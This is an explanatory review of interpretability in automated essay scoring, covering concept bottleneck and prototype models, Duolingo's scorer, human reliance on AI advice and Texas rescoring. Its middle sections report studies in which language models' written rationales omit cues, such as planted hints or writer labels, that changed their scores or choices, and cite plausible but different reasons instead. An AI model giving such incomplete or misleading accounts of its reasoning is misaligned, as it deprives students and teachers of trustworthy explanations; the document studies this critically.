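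Early concept bottlenecks needed human scores for every concept in the training data, which are expensive to collect. In Ludan and colleagues' 2023 text bottleneck model, a large language model instead proposes concepts from a few example texts and scores every text on each concept. The system then fits a linear output layer, finds texts that it still classifies badly, and prompts the language model for new concepts that might separate them. Across 12 datasets, it rivalled a fine-tuned DeBERTa model but fell short of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. This suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small on general text, though the study did not test the model on essay marking.

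In 2024, Sun and colleagues used a less resource-intensive method to build concept bottleneck large language models. The method measures how similar each training text is to each concept, using a separate model that converts sentences to vectors. It then trains a layer of the classifier to reproduce these similarities and adds a linear output layer with few weights. They reported accuracy close to that of ordinary classifiers, and sometimes higher.

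One step in this method assigns each concept to a single label and sets the concept's score to zero in any training text with a different label. If "clear explanations" belongs to the positive label, a comment that praises the explanations but complains about the workload, and is therefore labeled negative, would get a zero for clear explanations. The layer would then learn scores that reflect partly the label and only partly the concept, which makes them harder to interpret.

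How the network produces each concept score also remains unclear. The bottleneck shows that a grammar score of 2 lowered the mark, but not which errors led to the 2, or whether the score depended on errors at all. A teacher can check the score by marking the grammar herself, but if she has to do this for every concept, the scorer saves her little time.

### Information that leaks past the concept labels

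A concept score can carry more than its name suggests. Suppose that human raters tend to give longer essays higher marks, and that the developer trains both parts of the bottleneck together to predict those marks. The network can then lower its error by raising the grammar scores of long essays. An essay whose grammar deserves a 2 might get a 3 because it is long, and with the other scores unchanged its mark becomes

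2.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 3.5

The student's report would attribute the extra 0.2 to grammar, although it came from length. A teacher who corrects the grammar score to 2 brings the mark back to 3.3. This correction makes the explanation more accurate but may move the mark further from a human rater's. So if correcting a bottleneck's scores makes its marks agree less with human marks, the bottleneck is probably leaking.

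Concept scores can leak extra information more easily when they include decimals. Three concepts scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5 allow only 125 combinations, but scores such as 2.013 and 2.017 can carry information in digits that no teacher would look at. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that decimal scores can help predict a label even when the concepts themselves should not.

Rounding the concept scores reduces the leak but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Training the concept part on human scores for each concept, then freezing it before fitting the output weights, prevents the overall marks from changing the concept scores. This training order does not remove bias already present in the human scores, such as the halo effect.

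The list of concepts can also be incomplete. If no concept covers originality, an original essay gets no credit for it. Some designs add a second path from the text to the output, bypassing the concepts, to recover the lost accuracy. The named concepts then explain only part of the result, and a school should ask how much they leave unexplained.

### Prototype models

A prototype model classifies a new case by comparing it with a few stored examples. Rudin describes one for identifying birds, which compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on, but harder to train.

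Ming and colleagues adapted the idea to text and other sequences in 2019. The network converts each text to a vector and compares it with the vectors of the prototypes:

similarity = exp(−distance²)

A vector identical to a prototype has a similarity of 1, and a very distant one has a similarity near 0. During training, the method repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest training example, so that a person can read it.

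Suppose that a course-comment classifier has two prototypes. "The lectures were boring" has a weight of 2 towards the negative label, and "Great teacher" has a weight of −2. The new comment "The seminars were dull" is at a distance of 0.5 from the former and 1.2 from the latter. The similarities are 0.78 and 0.24, so

*z* = 2 × 0.78 − 2 × 0.24 = 1.08

and the squeezing formula gives a probability of 0.75 that the comment is negative. The explanation is that the comment resembles "The lectures were boring" more than it resembles "Great teacher". Influence functions also point to training examples, but they only estimate how those examples shaped the model. Here the two examples enter the calculation directly.

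For essays, this would resemble how human raters learn to mark. Raters for BESTEP, the test in Huang and colleagues' study, practise on authentic responses in training workshops before scoring live ones. A student could compare her own essay with the stored examples of a 3 and a 4.

The comparison would still not explain why the network gives two essays similar vectors. An opaque encoder produces those vectors, and two essays may be close because they have similar arguments, the same topic or the same length. Whole essays have so many features that a reader will nearly always find some plausible resemblance between two of them. The network therefore needs testing for the influence of length or spelling as much as any other neural scorer does.

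### The Duolingo English Test

*Interpretability from the Ground Up*, by Kim, Hardy and colleagues, finds that large-scale assessments still have no widely accepted way to make automated scoring interpretable. The language-learning company Duolingo, whose English test counts towards admission at many universities, is one provider that has tried. The design and accuracy figures below come from the company itself.

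According to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026), AI scores every answer on the Duolingo English Test (DET). The writing scorer measures many features of each response to evaluate four parts of writing ability, which the company calls subconstructs. The *DET technical manual* (2025) gives an example of a feature for each subconstruct.

| Subconstruct | Example of a feature |
|---|---|
| Content | Similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response |
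| Discourse coherence | A rating from 0 to 6 predicted by a language model fine-tuned on experts' ratings |
| Vocabulary | Share of words at an advanced level |
| Grammar | Average depth of the sentences' grammatical trees, which grows as clauses nest inside each other |

The test thus combines measured features with language models, but a language model's rating can affect the overall score only through its own subconstruct. Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai explain why in a 2026 report on the test, which Huang and colleagues summarise. Scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability", because it is much harder to find out why such a system gave a particular score. With separate subconstructs, Duolingo can measure what each one contributed to the overall score.

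Like a bottleneck's weights, the restriction limits how much an error in one rating can change the total. If coherence had a weight of 0.25, a coherence rating that was wrong by two points would change the total by only 0.5. An end-to-end scorer has no such limit, and Huang and colleagues found no substitute for one inside their 25 base models when they ran steering tests.

However, the design controls where a rating enters the score but not what the rating measures. A language model trained on experts' coherence ratings may also respond to grammar or length, since essays with good grammar tend to be coherent. Grammar would then count twice, once as grammar and once as part of coherence. Some measured features are also only rough signs of quality. Deeply nested clauses, for example, can reflect either skilful writing or poor control of sentence structure.

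Duolingo compared the writing scorer with expert raters on 2,460 test sessions. Human and machine scores correlated at 0.85, and scores from different human raters correlated at 0.87. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the company averaged the human ratings within each session for the first but used single responses for the second. Averages contain less random error, which favours the machine. The sessions also predate one of the current writing tasks, in which test takers summarise a conversation.

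Duolingo infers from the similar correlations that the scorers attend to the same subconstructs as human raters and weight them equally. This does not follow, as the one-mark-per-hundred-words program illustrates. The company is more careful with teachers, telling them that the AI uses language features as clues rather than judging writing as a human rater does. It also tells them that the AI agreed with humans "about 85% of the time", which looks like a misreading of the correlation. A scorer that was always exactly one point below the human rating would have a correlation of 1 but never agree with it.

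Duolingo tries to prevent gaming by giving very low scores to answers that are off topic or rely heavily on repetition. Relying on automated scoring can also affect what a test asks. Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, argues that it limits how fully a test like Duolingo's can represent academic English. ETS, which published the report, owns the competing TOEFL, but the argument is plausible because some skills, such as combining information from several long texts, are hard to score with features like those in the table.

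Test takers see little of the scorer's structure. Their results include subscores for reading, writing, listening and speaking, and for combinations of these, but not for the four parts of writing. A person with a disappointing writing score therefore cannot tell from the results whether the problem was coherence or grammar.

Reporting more component scores would help only if each were informative by itself. Duolingo tests its subscores by checking whether each predicts the ability it is meant to measure better than the overall score does. The overall score reduces the squared error in predicting a test taker's true writing ability by 97% compared with guessing the average, while the writing subscore reduces it by 93%. Only the speaking subscore and the combined speaking and writing subscore pass the test. The concept scores of a bottleneck model should be tested the same way before a teacher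 tells a student to work on cohesion because of a cohesion score of 3.

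## Explanations that language models write for their own scores

A user can ask a general language model for a score and the reasons for it in a single prompt, without the list of concepts and separate training that a concept bottleneck needs. The reply includes a written rationale, which is free text that gives reasons for the model's own output and often reads like a teacher's comment.

### Reasons before and after the score

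A grading prompt usually contains the task, the rubric, the student's text and a format for the reply. For example, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, supplied a question, an answer and a description of the levels from 1 to 10, and asked for a whole-number score with a brief justification.

The order of score and reasons matters because each token of a language model's reply depends on those before it. If the reasoning comes first, the model draws

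reasoning from P(reasoning | prompt, essay), then score from P(score | prompt, essay, reasoning)

The reasoning is now part of the input for the score and can change it. Researchers call such text a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to write a long one before every answer. If the score comes first, the model draws

score from P(score | prompt, essay), then justification from P(justification | prompt, essay, score)

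A justification that a model writes after its score cannot have influenced that score. If someone changed the score from 3 to 5 before the model wrote its justification, the model would probably justify the 5.

A model's explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful, whether the model writes it before or after the score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process. Reasoning can also help to produce a score while omitting a factor that mattered more.

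### Adding a cue that should not matter

The usual test of a written rationale adds a known influence to the prompt. For an essay scorer, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Score the essay with the ordinary prompt.
2. Add an irrelevant cue, such as "The student's teacher expects a 5", and score the essay again.
3. Keep the essays whose score moved to 5.
4. Count how many of their rationales mention the teacher's expectation.

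*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) established the approach of adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. In one version, the worked examples in the prompt always had "A" as the correct answer. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. The cues changed many answers, and cues toward wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models hardly ever mentioned the cues in their reasoning and instead gave other grounds for the cued answer. On questions about pairs of people, the models also gave answers that matched social stereotypes without naming the stereotype as a reason.

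Later models still leave out such cues. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, added hints to 2,000 multiple-choice questions. When a model switched its answer to the hinted option, its explanation mentioned the hint in 23% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B, after an adjustment for chance switches.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate ranged from 8% to 57% across four reasoning models, though the 57% comes from very few trials, and from 2% to 49% across seven ordinary chat models. Reasoning models were therefore not clearly more likely to mention the hint. The 20.7% includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had no need to mention it, so it does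 not measure how often the explanations were faithful.

Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, and the models said yes in 99.4% of replies. Mehta interprets this as deliberate omission. But the hint was still in the conversation, so the models could have first noticed it when asked.

Instructing the models in advance to report any hints raised the reporting rate to 100%. It also led to apparent reports in 68.2% of trials that contained no hint, lowered accuracy by 15.9 points and made the models follow hints more often. Some of the false reports may come from the scoring method, which searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and would count "I notice no hints" as a report. A school cannot assume that adding "state everything that influenced you" to a grading prompt will solve the problem.

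### Cues about the writer

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a version closer to essay marking. Six language models chose the better of two texts and then gave a reason. The researchers labelled one writer as educated and the other as uneducated, then swapped the labels in a second run. The table shows results for 100 pairs of short creative pieces. The shift is the difference between the two runs in how often the model chose the first text.

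| Model | Shift towards the "educated" writer, in points | Reasons that mention education |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.5% |

For Qwen3, the labels changed the verdict on at least 74 pairs. The 200 reasons from the two runs included only 26 mentions of education, so for at least 48 of those pairs, neither reason mentioned it. Labels for the writer's age also shifted verdicts on the creative pieces, but no reason mentioned them. An earlier experiment, *The Silent Judge* (2025), used labels for a text's source and date and found no mentions of them.

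A model's reasons can also cite something that had little effect on its choices. When the texts were factual answers, 46% of Qwen3's reasons mentioned the writer's ethnicity, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that affected the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. By these definitions, the ethnicity reasons appear unsound and the education reasons incomplete. Gender labels had little consistent effect on any of the models. All of the models are older than those now on sale.

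The cues most relevant to students are often facts in their files. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, describes a study by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently when the prompt gave a different race, social class or type of school for the student.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) examined both the decisions and the reasoning of seven models. They gave the models 1,500 synthetic university applications with academic records and personal statements. Each application had two versions that differed in one attribute. They counted an effect as unmentioned if the reasoning cited the attribute in no more than 30% of responses where the decision flipped.

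Three models admitted female applicants 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points more often than otherwise identical male ones, and four favoured minority applicants by 2.6 to 5.8 points. Grok 4.1 Fast had no effects that went unmentioned in its reasoning, because that reasoning discussed most demographic details.

Arcuschin and colleagues also used loan applications to compare QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a related model that had no reasoning training. Both had the same number of unmentioned influences. This is only one pair of models, but neither this comparison nor Mehta's results suggest that reasoning training fixes the problem.

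### Cues in the student's style

Leaving labels out of a prompt does not remove the student's writing style from the essay. Jadhav and colleagues wrote answers to 20 essay questions and rewrote each with grammar errors, informal language or phrasing typical of a non-native speaker. They instructed the models to grade only content and not to penalise style. The table shows how many points out of 10 the rewritten essays lost on average.

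| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The same changes to mathematics and programming answers made little difference. Slang can make an argument less precise, so some of the drop in essay scores may reflect content. Independent raters did not check this, and the essays are not real student work.

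The study asked for justifications but reports only scores. It would be useful to check how often the justifications mention informal language. If a justification instead called the argument underdeveloped, the student would see an acceptable reason for what was really a penalty for informal language, which the prompt had forbidden.

### Whether an omission makes a rationale unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that added-cue tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that affected a network's output, so omitting the cue does not make the stated reasons false. They first reproduced the usual result, finding that at least 80% of the chains of thought from three small models omitted a cue that had changed the answer. For two larger models, one of them a reasoning model, the rate was at least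 65%.

They then sampled many chains of thought for each question. If *c* out of *n* samples mention the hint, the chance of at least one mention among *k* of them is

1 − (ways to choose *k* from the *n* − *c* without a mention) / (ways to choose *k* from *n*)

If 2 of 10 samples mention the hint, a single sample drawn at random will mention it 20% of the time, and four drawn from the same ten will include at least one mention 67% of the time. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was a hidden tag or a visual mark, extra samples hardly helped the small models. The automatic check for mentions was also unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it flagged were genuine.

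This is a reasonable defence of the models, but it does not help a student who receives only one rationale. If only one of 16 versions contains the real reason, the student will probably get a version without it.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether the reasoning affects the answer. Suppose an essay scorer gives a 5 with probability 0.30 without a cue. Adding the cue but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 0.40, so the cue has a direct effect of 0.10. Removing the cue but inserting the reasoning that the model wrote with the cue present raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.55, an indirect effect of 0.25.

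For the professor's opinion, they found indirect effects in all three small models even when the reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore passed the hint's influence on to the answer without naming the hint, so a reader would not have known what had influenced the argument.

A simpler test removes the reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. If it does, the model may have written the reasoning to fit an answer it had already reached. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions what this test measures. A capable model may reach the right answer without written steps, so the steps may be unnecessary but still true.

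The best evidence in favour of written explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to similar cases. Eighteen models answered questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted their answers for profiles that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement achieved:

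gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30 = 27% of the possible improvement. Actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

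These profiles list a few facts, while an essay has far more properties that could affect its score. The result also depends on which cases are tested. When Luo and colleagues used the same measure on questions where a hint had changed the answer, the gains were negative (−8% and −19%). Explanations that are informative on ordinary cases can therefore be misleading on the cases that most need checking.

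### Ratings of teachers' feedback

In their study of mathematics lessons, Bueno and colleagues also compared SHAP with language models' own explanations of their scores. They used 6,005 15-minute segments, each rated by one expert on the seven-point scale. The ratings assessed teachers rather than students, and the texts were classroom conversations.

Eight models, including versions of BERT and DeBERTa, were fine-tuned on 4,775 segments. Nine general language models received only a prompt with a description of good feedback and an example for each score. None of the models scored the remaining 1,230 segments well. The best fine-tuned model, DeBERTa V3 large, had an average error of 0.96 points, the same as giving every segment the median rating. The prompted models' average errors ranged from 1.02 to 1.98 points.

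SHAP ranked the sentences for the fine-tuned models, while each prompted model was given the numbered sentences and the score and asked to list the ten sentences that had most influenced the score. The list is an extracted rationale produced after the score, not a written argument. The prompt also described the score as an expert's, so it did not ask the model to explain its own scoring.

Bueno and colleagues removed the ten sentences one at a time and rescored the transcript after each removal. The table gives the average fall in score for the six models they also tested with random deletions. A negative number means the score rose. The last column shows how much each model's scores normally vary.

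| Model | Sentences chosen by | Fall after 1 removal | Fall after 10 | Fall after 10 random removals | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.080 | 0.329 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.051 | 0.219 | 0.075 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.009 | 0.049 | −0.064 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | the model | 0.031 | 0.388 | −0.036 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the model | −0.017 | 0.174 | −0.076 | 1.60 |
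| Mistral Small | the model | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.77 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful, but the total effects alone do not show this. Across all the models, removing ten sentences lowered scores by an average of 0.18 points in the fine-tuned group and 0.17 in the prompted group. The largest drop came from removing the sentences on Qwen3's own list.

Two other comparisons favour SHAP. The fine-tuned models' scores vary much less, so a similar fall is larger relative to their normal range. The fall is 80% of a standard deviation for BERT large, compared with 34% for Qwen3 and 4% for Mistral Small. Removing the sentence that SHAP ranked first also had an immediate effect, whereas removing the sentence that a prompted model ranked first raised the average score for five of the nine prompted models. But rises and falls cancel out in these averages,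 so the average change can be small even when the removed sentences mattered a great deal in individual transcripts.

The comparison also changes the explanation method and the kind of model together, because it uses SHAP only for the fine-tuned models and the models' own lists only for the prompted ones. A difference could come from the explanation method or from how missing sentences affect each kind of model.

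A test across models partly separates these causes. When Bueno and colleagues removed sentences from the fine-tuned models' input, scores changed much less for sentences chosen by the language models than for those chosen by SHAP. This comparison keeps the scorer the same, but it tests the language models' lists on other models, so it does not show that the lists misdescribe the models that produced them.

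The reverse test is more relevant. Removing the sentence that SHAP ranked highest for a fine-tuned model often caused a large immediate shift in a prompted model's score, and further removals changed little. Bueno and colleagues report these results as curves, without exact values. A direct comparison would also require calculating Shapley values for the prompted models.

The language models and SHAP each selected ten sentences per transcript as evidence, and only one or two were the same. A random sample of the sentences that only the language models chose includes "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side." The sample for SHAP includes "1, 2, 3." and "635." A teacher would learn more from the language models' sentences, even if SHAP's had more effect on the score.

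### Feedback and evidence

Herrewijnen and colleagues defend written rationales as arguments that a person can evaluate, whether or not they describe the model's computation. Suppose a language model writes that the third paragraph of an essay makes a claim without an example. A teacher can check this criticism against the paragraph and the rubric. If it is right, the student can use it even if it had no effect on the score. A school that has to justify a score of 3 needs good reasons for it under the rubric, and a language model may supply some.

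Checking a rationale against the essay can show whether its statements are true, but not whether they led to the score. Most essays have enough strengths and weaknesses to support more than one mark. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' loan cases, two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Someone who checked either rationale against the file would have found its figures correct.

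A student who suspects that her informal English lowered her score needs a comparison of two versions of the essay, one in informal English and one in formal English, each scored several times to allow for random variation. The model's written rationale cannot settle the question, even if its comments on the essay are accurate. Huang and colleagues also caution that a rationale organised by rubric criteria does not show that the model scored those criteria separately.

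A rationale that resembles a human rater's comments also may not reflect how the model chose its score. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) measures how similar the two kinds of rationale are for essays from a large-scale test. High similarity would make a model's rationale plausible, but two markers can write the same comment and have different reasons for their scores.

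Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is true when a student uses the explanation to predict their next score. If a scorer penalised informal language but its rationale criticised the argument, the student could improve the argument and raise the score very little. The rule is too strict when the aim is to revise the essay, because a teacher can confirm that a criticism is sound.

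Rationales used as feedback also need a fairness check. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), adding a student attribute to the prompt, such as a learning disability or English learner status, strongly changed the wording of the feedback. These effects were often about ten times as large as those of the students' actual characteristics or of the essays.

Luo and colleagues propose changing the score to fit the explanation instead of making the explanation complete. A second language model lists the facts in the prompt and deletes those that the first explanation does not credit. The original model then answers again without seeing the deleted facts or its first reply. On the questions with hints, the correlation between a fact's effect on the answer and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

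The method depends on the second model finding every relevant fact, and on the new explanation attributing the score to the same facts as the old one. It could keep a student's name or first language from affecting a score, although it would be simpler to leave those details out of the prompt. It could not remove informal phrasing without rewriting the essay, and the model would then be scoring a text the student did not write.

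## What teachers do with explanations, and what appeals show

A faithful explanation helps a student only if the person who reads it makes a better decision as a result. Different experiments measure how much people trust an explanation, whether it helps them predict the model's output, or how often their final decisions are right. People often rate explanations highly even when the explanations do not make their final decisions more accurate.

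### Accepting the AI's advice, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, while others answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. For the reviews, a transformer recommended a label and LIME highlighted the words that supported it. The recommended LSAT answers came with short arguments written by people.

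In many earlier experiments, AI advice with explanations made people more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations could therefore seem to help just by making people follow the AI more often. To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that always following it would gain them little. In their study, the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

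On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's label and its stated confidence raised this to 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. The one-point difference could be due to chance, and explanations made no significant difference on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either.

The explanations did change people's behaviour, however. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An invented example shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose that an AI is right 84% of the time, and that people accept 94% of its correct labels and 40% of its wrong ones. If an explanation raises these rates to 96% and 50%, then

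accuracy without explanation = 0.84 × 0.94 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 0.886

accuracy with explanation = 0.84 × 0.96 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.886

Overall accuracy is unchanged, but people now catch 50% of the AI's errors instead of 60%, so a student's wrong score is less likely to be noticed.

The result was the opposite for book reviews. When the AI erred, people who saw its label explained did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes about books and so learned to rely on it less. Unlike teachers marking essays, participants found out after every answer whether they had been right.

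Improving the explanations did not help much. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than LIME's. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both labels whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Still, on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations combining both changes said the AI had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

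A later randomised experiment, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), compared unexplained AI advice with advice explained by important features, similar examples, or both. It found no evidence that any of these explanations helped people rely on the AI more appropriately.

### Tutors with an AI assistant

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a task from education. In it, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's written praise for a student was effective. Effective praise, for example, credits the student's effort and avoids stock phrases such as "good job". GPT-4 supplied a label, either alone or with highlighted words, a written reason, or both. Each person judged 20 pieces of praise in each condition, and GPT-4's label was wrong for four of the 20.

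| What people saw | Tutors: all decisions right | Others: all decisions right | Tutors: wrong when the AI was wrong | Others: wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors: seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 71% | 52% | 54% | 6.7 |
| Label only | 70% | 74% | 66% | 76% | 5.9 |
| Label and written reason | 73% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 10.3 |
| Label and highlights | 71% | 76% | 65% | 79% | 11.1 |
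| Label and both | 73% | 77% | 72% | 84% | 11.9 |

Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 80%, higher than either group's average in any condition. People without AI help misclassified about half of the four cases the AI got wrong, so these cases were already hard, and seeing the AI's wrong label led to more errors. Adding written reasons increased those errors further, while adding highlights had no detectable effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly raised overall accuracy, and both took much more time.

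Judging by the figures for tutors, adding a written reason to the label raised their accuracy from 79.4% to 84.5% when the AI was right and lowered it from 34% to 25% when the AI was wrong. If these rates held for a weaker AI, written reasons would cause more errors than they prevented once the AI was right less than about 64% of the time. The language models in the Cambridge study chose the right degree class for 63% of that university's essays. These estimates are rough because each person saw only four wrong labels per condition, and marking an essay is a different task from judging praise.

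The trained tutors benefited less from the AI than the other participants did, mainly because they overruled more of its correct labels. But they also accepted fewer of its wrong ones. A school that wants reviewers to catch errors would value this independence, even though it lowered the tutors' scores here.

### Trust in a wrong explanation

Lecturers can find an explanation convincing when it is wrong. For *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 university lecturers about neural networks that use clicks and video views to predict who will pass a course. The first five interviews were a pilot. The other 21 lecturers each considered two courses, and for each course they saw one explanation from LIME, one from SHAP and one that the researchers had deliberately spoiled by presenting signs of passing as signs of failing. The lecturers did not know which was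 which, or that one was spoiled.

For a classroom course in programming, 80% of lecturers trusted SHAP's explanation most. For an online version of the same course, the largest share, 40%, trusted the spoiled explanation most. Only three of the 21 lecturers preferred the same method for both of their courses. Across all courses, lecturers chose the spoiled explanation in 12 of 42 cases (29%), close to the one third expected from random choice.

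Swamy and colleagues think the lecturers may have trusted whichever explanation matched their existing beliefs about what makes students succeed. The explanations still prompted 18 of the 21 lecturers to suggest at least one improvement to a course, such as shorter videos or a more even spread of exercises. These may be good ideas, but they do not show that the explanations were correct.

Stated trust can also conflict with understanding. LIME's explanations of AI-writing detectors received the highest ratings but made students' predictions worse. Schoenegger and colleagues report that 27 of the 36 students had never used an explanation method before, and most staff at a misconduct hearing probably haven't either.

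### Graders who see the AI's score

AI assistance can make inexperienced graders more accurate. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones graded 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students, then could revise their scores after seeing an AI's scores, confidence and written explanations. Agreement with the official scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), rose from 0.53 to 0.66 for the trainees and from 0.71 to 0.77 for the experienced teachers, though the experienced teachers' gain could be due to chance. The AI alone reached 0.73.

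The experienced teachers rated the explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, the scores 4.6 and the confidence figures 4.8. Everyone saw all three together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A second look at the same essays might also have improved the grades without any AI. Isolating the effect of the explanations would require another group of graders who saw only the scores and confidence figures.

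These graders formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's. A teacher who checks an AI score often sees it before forming an opinion, which can make errors harder to correct. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them it came from either an AI or a person. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The researchers measured how unfair the mark still was after the teacher revised it.

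The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the wrong score was too harsh, the unfairness remaining after teachers reviewed it was 22% larger if the score carried an AI label. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh mark 1.0 point too low on average, they would leave the same mark from an AI 1.22 points too low. The effect is moderate, but it disadvantages students who have reason to complain. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that the study was meant to test the usual reassurance that a human will check the AI's work.

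That comparison was about the label on the score, not an explanation of it. Given the results with tutors, a fluent written explanation might make teachers even less likely to correct a harsh score. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered survey experiment with school teachers, was designed to study the effect of explanations.

A school can avoid the problem by having the teacher mark first, so that the AI can't influence that mark. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) recommends using a language model as a "second grader" that flags inconsistent marks for review. As at Virginia Tech, though, a careless mark won't be reviewed if the AI's mark happens to agree with it.

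### Flags for AI writing

Instructors who suspect AI writing often see a detector's result before they judge the essay. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026), an analysis of forum posts, describes instructors who use detectors to decide which work needs a closer look. One wrote that two detectors had flagged an essay and that "the cheating jumps off the page even without the detector". The instructor may be right, but cannot know how the essay would have looked without having seen the two flags.

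Flags from two detectors are weaker evidence than they seem if both detectors respond to the same features of the writing. Detectors can also disagree, and *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that accused students may raise this in their defence. It recommends supplementing a flag with records of the writing process, such as keystroke logs. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) suggests reviewing drafts, revision histories and the student's own account of the work.

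Such evidence can contradict the flag because it does not come from the detector. Even a perfectly faithful display of the words that led to the flag would only show how the detector produced it, not whether it was correct.

### Rescoring in Texas

Students and schools in Texas can have a person rescore an answer, a remedy that involves no explanation. The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) include written answers at every grade level. Since December 2023, an automated engine trained on thousands of human-scored answers has given about three-quarters of the written answers their first score.

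Menchaca reports that requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth to districts hearing about the process from each other and from the media, so it is not a sign that scoring got worse.

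The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with the Dallas school district's report that it alone asked for more than 4,600 reviews that year (News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). The two counts may cover different tests or periods, so the growth since 2024 could be less steep than it looks.

Rescoring can help individual students a great deal. In 2025, Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas submitted 59 students' tests for rescoring, and 22 came back with higher scores. Seven of those students went from failing to passing the English test. Some no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics class.

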